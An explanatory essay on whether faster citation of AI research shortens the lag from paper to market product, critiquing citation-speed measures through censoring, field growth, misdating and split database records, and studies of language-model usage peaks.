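# Whether faster diffusion of AI research shortens the path from paper to product

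## What is claimed, and what lies between a paper and a product?

Companies turn some published findings in artificial intelligence (AI) into products, such as translation services or chatbots. Diffusion is the spread of a finding from its authors to other researchers and to companies. Technology transfer is the narrower process of turning research results into patents, software or products. Scholars who study science measure diffusion mostly by counting citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, because large databases record them. No comparable database links products to the papers behind them. Citations have therefore become the usual evidence for how fast AI research spreads, and some authors also use them as evidence for how fast it reaches the market.

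### The claim and its missing step

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the argument in full in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They sorted 106,622 papers published by 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 into five subfields, such as computer vision and machine learning, and followed each subfield over time. In their discussion, they write that key methods now turn more rapidly into "shared reference points", meaning results that most later papers in an area cite, build on or compare against. They argue that companies can then join in sooner, which allows "emerging research to be more rapidly transformed into market-oriented technologies".

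Data support the claim that AI research is spreading faster. Papers that reached 25 citations took about 1,150 days to do so in the early years and about 700 in the later ones. There are no comparable data showing that this shortens the path to a product. Of the twelve indicators Li and colleagues used, five describe citations, five describe co-authorship, and two describe how much authors produce and how often they change topic. None measures products, patents, licences or sales.

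Li and colleagues have one indicator that involves companies, the share of papers with industry collaboration. They searched authors' stated affiliations for 171 keywords, among them "inc", "corp" and "Google", and counted a paper if at least one author matched, so a paper written entirely inside Google counts as collaboration. In machine learning the share fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024, which they read as a slowdown in technology transfer. They also report that citation sped up in all five subfields. On their reading, machine learning is spreading faster among researchers but moving more slowly into industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that faster diffusion shortens the path to product. They suggest that companies now do more of this research in-house and so write fewer papers with universities. If that is right, co-authorship is a poor measure of transfer in either direction.

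They list misidentified authors, undercounted citations and the choice of indicators as limitations, but not the absence of product data. The statement about markets may still be true, but it is an inference, and testing it requires some knowledge of what happens between a paper and a sale.

### How AI researchers publish

Computer scientists publish chiefly at conferences, while other sciences rely on journals. Most important AI papers first appear as preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review (evaluation by other researchers), usually on a free server called arXiv. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not peer-review it. Any peer review comes later, on the conference's schedule.

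Review for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) takes about twenty weeks. *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, and NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the presentations for December. A team that posted its preprint on the day of the deadline made its work available twenty weeks before the decision and about seven months before the presentation. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to submit a paper after posting a preprint that names them, and tells reviewers not to search for it. The handbook also asks authors to treat anything that appeared online before 1 March 2026 as earlier work, whether preprint or published paper. Researchers may therefore have to compare their work with a method that no referee has read.

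Review is a written exchange in which reviewers submit reports, the authors reply, both sides discuss, and senior reviewers called area chairs make a recommendation. NeurIPS makes the reports public for accepted papers. It encourages authors to supply their code but does not require it, so a paper may come with a working program or only a description of one.

The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the submissions. Preprints of rejected papers can stay online, and other researchers and companies remain free to use what they contain.

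### How a finding gets into a company

The best-known evidence on this is old and comes from outside AI. In *Links and Impacts*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) used a survey of research managers in American manufacturing to study how work at universities and government laboratories reached their firms. The main channels were papers and reports, conferences, informal conversation and consulting. In *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, an earlier talk on the same 1,267 responses, Walsh (2001) ranked publications at the top and hiring, joint ventures, patents and licences at the bottom, except in the drug industry. The channels also worked together, as when someone at a firm read a paper and then arranged to meet its author.

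That ranking favours the claim of Li and colleagues, since it makes open publication the main route into industry. Two other results from the survey give the claim less support. Walsh found that 29% of American manufacturing used university findings but only 8% developed prototypes from them, so a company can benefit from a paper without building anything derived from it. Cohen and colleagues found that public research helped firms finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. Walsh contrasted this feedback between universities and firms with the older "linear model", in which a university makes a discovery and hands it to industry to sell. When a firm uses a new paper to fix a product that is nearly ready, the time from paper to sale can be very short, even though the product originated years earlier.

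AI firms also gain research knowledge by hiring researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a brain drain from universities that has left companies over-represented at the major conferences. Firms also write papers with universities. According to earlier work cited in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this carries knowledge both ways, with academics learning which problems firms face. A firm can also buy a licence to a university's patent or code.

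A company can also download a trained model or a program, which researchers often release along with the paper. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) notes that taking a model from a public repository is much easier than rebuilding a method from its written description. It calls the speed of transfer from AI research to industry exceptional among the sciences, and points to the tens of thousands of models released alongside publications. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and finds that uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. But these counts don't show when anyone sold a product made from the models.

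Much of the most advanced work does not have to move between organizations to become a product. Stanford HAI attributes over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry. When the same company owns the finding and the product, "transfer" means a handover between two of its teams, and the company may publish a paper before the product, after it or never.

### The stages, and where the path ends

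It helps to break the path into stages and to ask what evidence each one leaves behind.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can date |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | The authors put the paper online | The preprint |
| Noticed | Other researchers read it and mention it | The first citations |
| Reused in research | Other teams build on the method or test their own against it | Later citations, comparisons in later papers |
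| Coded in common tools | Programmers add the method to software that many people use | The software release |
| Patented or engineered | A company files a patent or builds the method into a working system | The patent filing; engineering is mostly invisible |
| Sold | Customers can obtain a product that uses the method | The launch, if the company discloses what is inside |

The commercialisation lag is the time from a finding's first public appearance (the top row) to the first market product that uses it (the bottom row). The citation measures of Li and colleagues cover the second and third rows. Faster progress through those stages shortens the whole lag only if they were delaying the product. A company that already knows of a method and is waiting for cheaper chips gains nothing when academics start citing the method a year earlier.

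Real cases also skip rows or reverse their order. Researchers may release code the day they post the paper, a company may file its patent before publishing anything, and much software reaches customers without a patent.

Researchers use patents to study technology transfer because they are public, dated and full of references. The standard trace is the patent-to-paper citation, a reference in a patent to a scientific paper. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found that for most papers in medicine and biology, citations from patents generally came later than citations from other papers. Some scholars take a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventor learned from it, while others take it only as a sign that the paper and the invention concern related subjects. Patent examiners also add some of the references. A patent shows that someone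 sought legal protection for an invention, but the invention may never go on sale.

The last row also needs a firm boundary. First sale is when a product using the finding becomes available to customers. Wide adoption, when many people or firms come to use it, happens later and is usually much slower. It depends on prices, habits, regulation and organisations' willingness to change how they work. A method could reach its first customer within a year of the preprint and take another fifteen years to become common. Li and colleagues treat the two together when they credit close collaboration among AI researchers with the "rapid translation and widespread application" of the technology. Their argument about the speed of transfer concerns first sale, so slow adoption would not be evidence against it.

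### Four ways in which fast citation and fast products could be related

If AI papers gather citations sooner and AI products also follow sooner, Li and colleagues would explain the earlier products by the faster spread of knowledge that the citations reflect. Companies hear of a method earlier, so they start work earlier. To test this, one would look for similar findings that became public at different times for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as an accident of a conference calendar, and check whether the products based on the earlier findings came out on earlier dates. The comparison has to use calendar dates because the commercialisation lag is measured from when a paper is posted. If a team posts in May instead of December and the product launches on the same day regardless, the measured lag grows by seven months although nothing has slowed down.

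A common cause could produce the same pattern, and money seems a plausible candidate. A rich company can make its papers well known and develop products quickly without either affecting the other. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements of about 49,800 conference papers. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work. But companies may choose to fund researchers who would have been highly cited anyway.

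Computing power is a weaker candidate than one might expect. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers on language processing and extracted the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) that researchers reported using. Ten times the reported capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile, and knowing the hardware barely improved their predictions of citations. Only 38.5% of the papers stated both the type and the number of chips, and the measure omits how long the chips ran, so the true link could be stronger. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a stronger association between citations and total computing speed, and a modest one with the number of GPUs. But the stronger association comes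 from data on whole institutions, and those with the most computing power also tend to have money and famous researchers.

All three studies measure only citations, so they support the link between the common cause and citations but don't test its link to products. The decisive test would compare papers with similar funding and computing power to see whether the quickly cited ones still reached the market sooner. If a common cause explains the faster path to market, that difference should shrink or disappear.

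Use of a paper's results can also lead to citations. Among the most-cited papers that Li and colleagues list is the one describing PyTorch, a free software library for building AI models. Programmers were already using PyTorch when that paper appeared in 2019, and many of its citations simply acknowledge the tool. A successful commercial product could likewise bring citations to the research behind it. This would be visible in the dates, because citations would rise after the launch, and a delayed launch would delay the rise. In practice, influence may run both ways, because companies also learn from the people who cite them. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), which compares the text of company papers with the text of patents, finds that papers which prompted more follow-on research tended to have more varied uses in the originating company's own inventions. That is an association with patents,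 but it suggests that citations and inventions can each lead to more of the other.

Finally, the two trends may be unrelated. The number of AI papers has grown enormously, and so has the total number of references they contain, so a new paper could reach 25 citations sooner even if no reader learned of it any earlier. Better software or more investors could separately shorten the time to a first product. Two trends that move in the same direction for twenty years will correlate whatever the reason. Comparing papers from the same subfield and the same year would remove the effect of the long trend. If the quickly cited papers reach a first product no sooner than the slowly cited ones, citation speed does not predict how soon a product will appear.

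## How is citation speed measured, and what distorts it?

The main result of Li and colleagues, the fall from about 1,150 days to about 700, depends on when they start counting for each paper and which papers they leave out. Other researchers have chosen differently, and some have used the same name for different quantities. All of these measures can also change for reasons unrelated to how soon anyone reads a paper, such as growth in the number of papers or a wrong date in a database.

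### The common measures

| Measure | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first citation | Date of the first citing paper minus date of publication | How soon anyone responds |
| Days to *n* citations | Date of the *n*th citation minus date of publication | How soon a body of later work forms |
| Citation velocity | *n* divided by the days to *n* citations | The same, written as a rate |
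| Average age of references | Mean of (year of the citing paper minus year of the cited paper) over a reference list | How recent the work is that researchers draw on |
| Time to peak | Year of greatest use minus year of release | How soon use stops rising |

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, used the simplest measure, time to first citation. They combined arXiv's submission records with citation data from the research search engine Semantic Scholar and found that AI preprints from 2014–2019 were first cited after about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, on average. One citation is weak evidence of diffusion, since it may come from the same authors' next paper, but its timing does have some predictive value. Kumari, Uddin and colleagues (2020) found that robotics and AI publications from 2008 to 2017 were more likely to gain further citations if the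 first came early.

Li and colleagues decided against this measure because AI papers often collect citations as preprints, before their formal publication. Instead, they count the days *D* a paper takes to reach *n* citations and define its velocity as *n*/*D*. They apply a threshold of 25 citations to every paper that has at least that many, and a threshold of 100 to the top 20% of papers by total citations. They chose 25 because it is close to the median, which implies that roughly half of the papers are left out. In their list of the fastest papers, they convert velocity to a yearly rate, so a paper that took 59 days to reach 25 citations has a velocity of 25/59 × 365.25, or about 155 citations a year.

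Averaging days and averaging velocities can give very different results. If one paper reaches 25 citations in 10 days and another in 1,000, the average time is 505 days, or about 18 citations a year. But the average of the two velocities is about 461 citations a year, because the fast paper dominates it. The trend that Li and colleagues report uses days, so it isn't affected by this problem.

Researchers calculate the average age of a paper's references by counting back from the year it was published. A paper from 2025 that cites work from 2024, 2022 and 2014 has references with an average age of five years. Researchers can calculate this on the day the paper appears, without waiting for other papers to cite it.

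Time to peak applies best to things that people use for a while and then replace. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how scientists used 62 large language models. A model's time to peak is the number of years after its release, τ, at which the most papers use it. Yearly counts are noisy, so she fitted a parabola, β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ², and took its highest point, which is at τ = −β₁/(2β₂). For models released in 2022, taken together, β₁ was 1.05 and β₂ was −0.26, which puts the peak at about two years.

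Semantic Scholar's "citation velocity" measures something different. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version archived in July 2023, define it as a weighted average of a paper's citations over the last three years, or over fewer years for newer papers. When the site introduced the term in 2016, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described a version for authors, based on the average rate at which other people had cited their papers in recent years. A paper from 2005 that took six years to gather 25 citations but now collects 300 a year would have a high velocity on Semantic Scholar and a very low one under the formula of Li and colleagues. Semantic Scholar's number measures present popularity, so it can't show whether a finding spread quickly when it was new. *Distance and velocity measures*, a study of research funded by the US National Science Foundation, uses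 "citation velocity" in yet another sense, for the lag before other papers cite a work.

### Recent papers have had no time to be slow

Any measure of how long something takes to happen is less reliable for recent papers. The data end before slow events have happened, so slow cases are missing from recent years. Statisticians call this right-censoring.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that nothing changes from one year to the next. In every year's batch of papers, a third reach 25 citations after one year, a third after three years and a third after six. A researcher who averages only the papers that have already reached 25 will get these results:

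| Years since publication | Papers that have reached 25 | Their average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 3.3 years |
| 5 | Two thirds | 2 years |
| 2 | One third | 1 year |

The average time to citation falls from 3.3 years to 1 when plotted by year of publication, because recent papers that are slow to be cited haven't had time to be counted. The drop therefore doesn't show that research is spreading more than three times as fast.

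This problem could affect Li and colleagues' results. Their papers run from 2000 to mid-2024, and they count only those that reached the threshold. Their article appeared in May 2026, so even if they collected citations until then, they could have followed a paper presented in December 2023 for only about 900 days. They could not have recorded such a paper as taking 1,150 days, the average for the early period. They recognise that papers published after 2020 have had too little time to collect all their citations, and they suggest this and the pandemic as reasons why total citations fall after that year. However, they don't apply the point to citation speed.

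It is harder to say how much of their trend censoring explains. The time to 25 citations fell most between 2010 and 2019, and even the latest of those papers had about five years to collect citations by the end of 2024. Censoring should therefore affect them less than the papers of 2023. It may still matter, since observing papers for only five years reduced 3.3 years to 2 in the invented example. Li and colleagues also mention counting citations "within a fixed time window after publication", but they don't give its length. A three-year window, for example, would make the periods comparable if they dropped every paper with less than three years of citation data.

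Another weakness of the measure for highly cited papers is that it selects the top 20% by total citations to date. A paper from 2005 has had two decades to collect citations and may have reached the top 20% after a slow start, but a paper from 2023 has had only a few years, so the recent papers in the top 20% are almost by definition the ones that started fast.

Survival analysis can account for papers that haven't yet reached a citation threshold. Medical statisticians use it for trials that end while many of the patients are still alive. They keep those patients in the analysis, because a patient who is alive after two years is known to have survived for more than two years. In the same way, a paper with 12 citations after two years is known to need more than two years to reach 25.

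The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time papers reach the threshold, it multiplies the share still below the threshold by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of papers that reach it at that moment and *n* is the number that were below it and still under observation just before.

To see it work, take 300 papers from each row of the table above, 900 in all.

- After one year, 300 of the 900 reach 25 citations. The share still below is 1 − 300/900, or two thirds.
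- By year three, observation has ended for the papers that are only two years old. Of the 400 others still below 25, 200 now reach it, which halves the share to one third.
- By year six, only the oldest batch is under observation. Its last 100 papers reach 25, and the share drops to zero.

The area under this curve is the average time: 1 × 1 + 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3.3 years. The method gives the right answer even though observation ended before most of the slow papers finished.

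Pooling the batches this way assumes that papers from different years behave alike, which is the point in dispute. A researcher could test for a change by drawing a separate curve for each publication year and comparing the curves at the same paper age. In the example, a third of the papers in every batch have 25 citations after two years, so the apparent acceleration disappears. Papers that never reach 25 stay in the calculation, and the curve levels off above zero. The researcher then can't calculate a meaningful average time, but can still report the share of all papers that reached 25 within two years. Li and colleagues could calculate this share from the kind of data they already have.

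Time to peak is also subject to censoring, because a model whose use is still rising has no peak yet. Trišović excludes such models. There were only three, but they are the ones that might have peaked late. In her results, models released in 2019, which she observed for seven years, peaked after 4.0 years. Those from 2021, with five years of data, peaked after 2.9, and those from 2023, with three years, after 1.5. In each group the peak falls roughly halfway through the observation period. A real shortening could produce this pattern, but so could fitting parabolas to progressively shorter periods of data.

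Trišović tested for this by keeping only models with at least four years of data. The estimated shortening for each later year of release dropped from 27% to 18%. She argues that the estimate would have fallen toward zero if the shortening were only an artefact, and the result does make it more likely that some of the shortening is real. But the remaining models still had records of different lengths, from four to seven years. A stricter test would cut every model's record to its first four years and compare how many had peaked by then.

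### More papers mean more citations

A paper reaches 25 citations sooner in a field that publishes more papers, even if the same share of them cite it. Suppose 0.1% of the papers published each year cite a certain paper. If the field publishes 10,000 papers a year, the paper gains 10 citations a year and reaches 25 in two and a half years. If the field publishes 40,000, the paper gains 40 a year and reaches 25 in seven and a half months.

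AI research has grown by far more than a factor of four. Tang and colleagues counted 3.8 AI preprints an hour on arXiv in 2019, over 148 times the rate in 1994. Some of that increase occurred because researchers became more likely to post their papers on arXiv, so it overstates the field's growth. Longer reference lists also add citations, since a paper with 40 references produces twice as many as one with 20.

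The example assumes that the paper keeps its share of a larger field. Most papers can't, because they compete for attention with more new papers. If the number of papers quadruples and then holds steady, and reference lists stay the same length, the average paper ends up with about as many citations as before. Growth should therefore shorten the time most for leading papers, whose share holds up as the field expands. Li and colleagues base their argument about markets on these papers, which serve as shared reference points. While a field is still growing, ordinary papers also benefit, because each year's papers are outnumbered by the later ones that might cite them.

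Using a fixed list of conferences or journals doesn't remove the effect. Šubelj and Fiala, in *Publication Boost in Web of Science Journals*, found that the rising number of articles in Web of Science, a large citation database, changed how citations were distributed among papers. In physics, the growth came mainly from existing journals publishing more articles rather than from new journals. Li and colleagues follow the same 13 conferences, but those conferences now publish many more papers, and the citations can come from anywhere.

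Growth can also push the average the other way. A paper that would have stopped at 10 citations in a small field may slowly gather 30 in a large one, which adds a slow paper to the calculation that would otherwise have been left out. The net effect depends on how many such papers there are.

One correction is to raise the threshold in proportion to the size of the field. In the example, 25 citations among 10,000 papers a year is equivalent to 100 among 40,000, and reaching 100 again takes two and a half years. Li and colleagues use 25 in every period, so their figures combine any change in researchers' behaviour with the growth of the field. The uncorrected number is still useful to a company that waits until 25 other teams have tried a method, because that point comes sooner in a larger field even if researchers' behaviour hasn't changed.

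Growth affects each of the other measures differently. If the number of papers rises by a constant proportion *g* each year, and researchers choose references at random from everything ever published, the average reference is 1/*g* years old. That is 20 years when the field grows by 5% a year and 4 years when it grows by 25%. Faster growth therefore makes references younger even if researchers have no preference for new work.

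Growth in a field tends to lengthen the measured time to peak. Suppose 2% of papers use a model in its first year, 3% in its second and 2.5% in its third, while the field grows from 10,000 papers to 15,000 and then 20,000. The share peaks in the second year, but the number of papers goes from 200 to 450 to 500 and peaks in the third. Trišović divides each model's counts by its own maximum, which puts large and small models on the same scale but doesn't remove this delay. If anything, steady growth of the field makes her peaks look later than they were.

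### Wrong dates and split records

Li and colleagues' tables misdate two of the most famous papers in AI. One introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two models compete so that one learns to produce realistic images or other data. The tables date it to 2017 and show it reaching 25 citations in 17 days, but Microsoft (2017) traces it to the 2014 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). The wrong date probably comes from a later version, since a database entry for *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) lists the paper in a Japanese journal from that year.

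The other is the AlexNet paper, which described an unusually accurate program for recognising objects in photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented it at NIPS as *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and a magazine reprinted it under the same title in June 2017 (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017). Li and colleagues date the paper to 2017 and report that it took 20 days to reach 25 citations, but researchers had been citing it for more than four years before the reprint appeared.

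A handful of mistakes like these can't change an average over tens of thousands of papers much, but they can fill a list of the fastest ones. That list also includes a complete volume of conference proceedings from 2024, counted as a single paper. The fastest entry, an image-recognition model called CSWin Transformer, has a velocity of 9,131 citations a year, which means that it reached 25 citations in one day. Researchers can't write and publish 25 papers in response to a new one within a day, so they must have been citing an earlier version.

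If a team posts a preprint seven months before the conference and citation time is measured from the conference, the result is about 210 days too short, so a true 700 days appears as 490. This error could affect a large share of recent papers. Few authors posted preprints in 2000 and most AI authors do now, so the measured time could fall by 30% while the true time stayed the same. Li and colleagues credit the rise of preprints and shared code for much of the acceleration. Preprints may well have helped findings spread, but part of the apparent acceleration could come from measuring from the conference instead of the preprint.

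Split records can cause the opposite error. Li and colleagues took their citations from OpenAlex, an open database that they say treats the preprint, the conference paper and the journal version as separate records. A paper with 20 citations to its preprint and 20 to its conference version has 40 in all, but neither record reaches 25. For *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most current language models), they report 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex. Their list of most-cited papers, also drawn from OpenAlex, gives 21,210 for the same paper.

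They argue that such errors hardly affect comparisons between subfields, because all the data come from one source. That is reasonable if authors in every subfield post preprints about equally often. It is much less convincing for comparisons over time, because the share of papers with more than one version has risen a lot since 2000. Starting the clock late makes recent papers look faster, while splitting their records makes them look slower, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

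The remedy is to merge all versions of a paper and measure citation speed from the date the earliest one became public. This takes some work because databases store different dates. Semantic Scholar, for example, shows either the print date or the online date, depending on what the publisher or other source supplies.

### Citing a paper without using it

Even a perfectly dated citation shows only that one paper mentions another. Authors cite work they have built on, but they also cite work to give background, criticise it or show that they know the literature. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the institute that built Semantic Scholar, told Communications of the ACM that many references are "throwaway citations", included for completeness. He estimated that of 700 papers citing a given work, perhaps 20 were really influenced by it. That was an illustration, not a measurement, but it led the site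 to offer a separate count of influential citations. Its software identifies these from how often the citing paper mentions the work and the words around each mention.

Trişović collected 108,514 papers that cited the language models in her sample. She used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify each citation, based on the sentences around it, as a background mention, use of the model as it was, or use after further training. Only 22,504 of the papers, or 21%, had used a model in their research. In a check against sentences labelled by hand, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly marked 6% of the background mentions as use and found only 58% of the sentences that described use. The true share is therefore uncertain, but a large majority of the citations seem to have been background mentions.

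That 21% also comes from a favourable case, since a language model is a tool that people can run. Use is harder to tell from mention when a paper presents a theorem or a training technique. Counting mentions as use distorts citation speed as well as totals, because a striking result can collect 25 background mentions within months, before any other team has made the method work.

Once a tool becomes part of a standard software package, researchers may use it without citing the original paper, and Trišović notes that this makes older models appear to fall out of use sooner than they do. Commercial use shows up even less in citations, because an engineer who builds a published method into a product has no need to write a paper about it. The first commercial use of a finding may therefore never add a citation.

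## Do AI researchers take up new work faster than they used to?

AI researchers probably do take up new work faster than they used to, but by less than the published figures suggest. Papers gather citations sooner, AI papers cite more recent work, and scientists' use of a new language model peaks earlier. Growth of the field could account for much of the change in citations and references, and short usage records could account for much of the change in when model use peaks.

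### Time to 25 and 100 citations

Li and colleagues report an average fall from about 1,150 days to 700, but the rate of change varied by subfield. In research on the web and information retrieval, the time to 25 citations fell only from 1,000 days to 800. Highly cited papers in computer vision changed the most. Across all subfields, the top 20% of papers took an average of 1,100 days to reach 100 citations in 2010 and 800 by 2019, but in computer vision the time fell from 1,100 days to 400. Selecting papers by total citations favours recent ones that were cited quickly, so the true fall is probably smaller.

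Counting from the conference instead of the preprint could explain a good part of the drop to 700 days. In the extreme case, where every recent paper was online seven months before its conference and no older paper was online early, the recent figure would rise to 910 days and the drop would shrink from 450 days to 240.

The field's growth could easily account for the remaining 240-day drop. If a paper keeps its share of the field's citations, 26% growth in the field is enough to cut the time from 1,150 days to 910, and AI has grown many times over. The time probably didn't fall further because most papers' share of citations has shrunk.

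Time to first citation has fallen more steeply. Tang and colleagues found that AI preprints from 2000–2007 took about five times as long to get a first citation as those from 2014–2019. But they collected the preprints in February 2020, so a preprint from 2019 counted toward the average only if someone had cited it within about thirteen months.

First citations also often come from a paper's own authors, who already know about the work. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that self-citations made up, on average, 56% of the citations to the 255 papers first cited within six months of publication, compared with 42% for papers first cited in the following six months. A shorter wait for a first citation may therefore partly mean that teams publish their own follow-up papers sooner.

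### The age of reference lists

Reference lists avoid the problem of incomplete recent data. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, collected the references of about 300,000 arXiv preprints from 2013 to 2022. They averaged the age of the references within each paper, then across the papers in each category and year. The mean for four AI categories fell from just over 12 years to just under 7. The average change in four other areas of computer science was small.

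| arXiv category | 2013 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Information theory | 9.7 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Networking | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.4 | 14.2 |

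The 17.6 years for general AI in 2013 looks like an error. The category had 1,383 papers that year but only 663 the next, when the average age was 12.2 years. A bulk upload of older papers would explain both the extra papers and their old references. Without this category, the AI average still falls substantially, from 10.5 years to 6.6, and nearly all of the drop had happened by 2020.

Nguyen and Eger think AI papers cite newer work because the field has grown, not because researchers have started ignoring old work. Submissions to the main computational linguistics conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so an author in 2022 had many more new papers to choose from. Cryptography, the only non-AI computing category with a clear fall in reference age, fits this explanation because its yearly preprints had grown about sixfold.

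A rough calculation shows how much growth in the literature could, by itself, lower the average age of references. Suppose that researchers choose references at random from everything published so far, that the average reference was 10.5 years old in 2013, and that the literature had grown steadily until then. If yearly output then rises fivefold by 2022, papers from before 2013 make up about a third of the literature and are 19.5 years old on average. The newer papers average 3.3 years, which brings the overall average to 8.4. If output rises 22-fold instead, as preprints did in the three categories, the overall average drops to 4.9.

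The observed 6.6 years lies between these results. Fivefold growth would account for just over half of the fall, while 22-fold growth would predict a larger fall than the one observed. The true growth is hard to estimate because the number of preprints also rose as more authors began to post them.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2025) disagree with Nguyen and Eger about growth and about whether AI is unusual. Their study, *Citation Amnesia*, sampled papers from 1980 to 2023 across 20 fields in the OpenAlex database. It found that many fields, including psychology and mathematics, have recently begun to cite fewer old works. The decline was still largest in natural language processing (NLP), at 12.8% from its peak in 2015, compared with 5.5% in machine learning and an average of 2.2% in the other fields.

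These declines are far smaller than the 44% that Nguyen and Eger found for natural language processing (NLP). Differences between the samples may explain the gap. OpenAlex can place one paper in several fields, so its NLP category includes work that also belongs to linguistics or psychology, while arXiv holds mainly papers by researchers who post preprints. If the samples do explain the gap, references became younger mostly among the researchers closest to the centre of the field. Wahle and colleagues also found that NLP papers had cited more and more old work from 1990 until 2015, a trend that the recent decline reversed.

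To rule out growth as the cause, Wahle and colleagues divided the average reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and NLP still showed a decline of 10.4%. But this division can't remove the effect of growth. References get younger when a field grows, so a correction would have to raise the result, while dividing by the logarithm of a larger number of papers lowers it further.

Wahle and colleagues found that in computer science between 2010 and 2020, the age of references fell as the number of papers rose (a correlation of −0.54), as expected if growth in publishing shifts citations toward newer work. But between 2000 and 2010, both rose together (0.62), so growth can't be the only influence. According to earlier work they cite, online access made older papers easier to find, which may have outweighed the effect of growth in those years.

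More recent figures are harder to compare. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), papers published in 2025 on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, cited work that was 3.6 years old on average. The average was 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics, an older topic. A young topic has little old work to cite, so the low figure for reward models doesn't mean that researchers now take up new work faster.

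Language models may also start to distort the measure. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citations chosen by people and by language models, and found that the models tended to choose older work. The gap reached about three years for citations that contrast one result with another. It remained when the comparison covered only works from before 2024, so the models' lack of information about the newest papers doesn't fully explain it. If researchers use language models to choose more of their citations, reference lists could get older even while the researchers read newer work.

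### How soon use of a language model peaks

Trišović's study comes closest to a direct measure of uptake because she separated use of a model from mention of it. She found a clear peak in use for 57 of her 62 language models. She regressed the logarithm of each model's time to peak on its year of release and found a slope of −0.318. This means that time to peak was about 27% shorter for each later year of release (e^−0.318 ≈ 0.73).

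She also found that lifespan, the period during which a model's yearly use stays above half its peak, shortened by about 23% per release year. The result for time to peak barely changed when she counted each family of models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, only once, and it grew to 30% when she controlled for model size. Year of release predicted both measures better than a model's size, design or openness did.

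However, part of this trend could come from newer models having shorter records. Models released in each year from 2019 to 2023 peaked after 4.0, 3.4, 2.9, 2.0 and 1.5 years, respectively, and the data covered them for at most 6.5, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 years. In every group, the peak came 57% to 64% of the way through the observable period.

Trišović checked her estimate by dropping the youngest models, expecting it to fall sharply toward zero if it were an artefact. One can test that expectation by running the same regression on artificial peaks, each set at exactly 60% of the observable period.

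| Minimum observable age | Release years left | Shortening per year found by Trišović | Shortening if every peak falls at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2019–2023 | 27% | 21% |
| 3 years | 2019–2022 | 24% | 19% |
| 4 years | 2019–2021 | 18% | 17% |

The artefact would shrink only from 21% to 17%. With the strictest limit, it would produce almost all of her estimate, so her check can't distinguish a real shortening from an artificial one.

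The fitted curves can also show a peak before use has peaked. Models from 2023 have only three yearly counts, and a parabola passes exactly through any three points. If 20, 90 and 100 papers use a model in its first three years, its use is still rising, but the parabola peaks at about 2.2 years, inside the observed period. Trišović's rules would class that model as having peaked.

Her results for models of the same age are better evidence of a real change. Between the ages of 1.5 and 2.5 years, her fitted curve rises by about a fifth of peak use for the 2019 models and falls by about two fifths for the 2023 models. A short record can hide a late peak, but it wouldn't cause a decline in use. Missing papers might explain some of the decline, because her data come from a February 2026 copy of Semantic Scholar, which may not yet have listed everything from 2025. The decline seems too large for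 this to be the whole explanation.

Even a real decline in time to peak doesn't have to mean that each generation of models ages faster. Adding the time to peak to the year of release puts the five peaks at 2023.0, 2023.4, 2023.9, 2024.0 and 2024.5. All five groups reached peak use within about eighteen months of each other, soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If a wave of better models displaced the older ones at about the same time, a model from 2019 would have had four years to spread and one from 2023 only eighteen months. Models released in 2024 and 2025 offer a test, because they should peak after about a year or less if her trend continues, but their time to peak should stop falling or rise again if there was a single wave.

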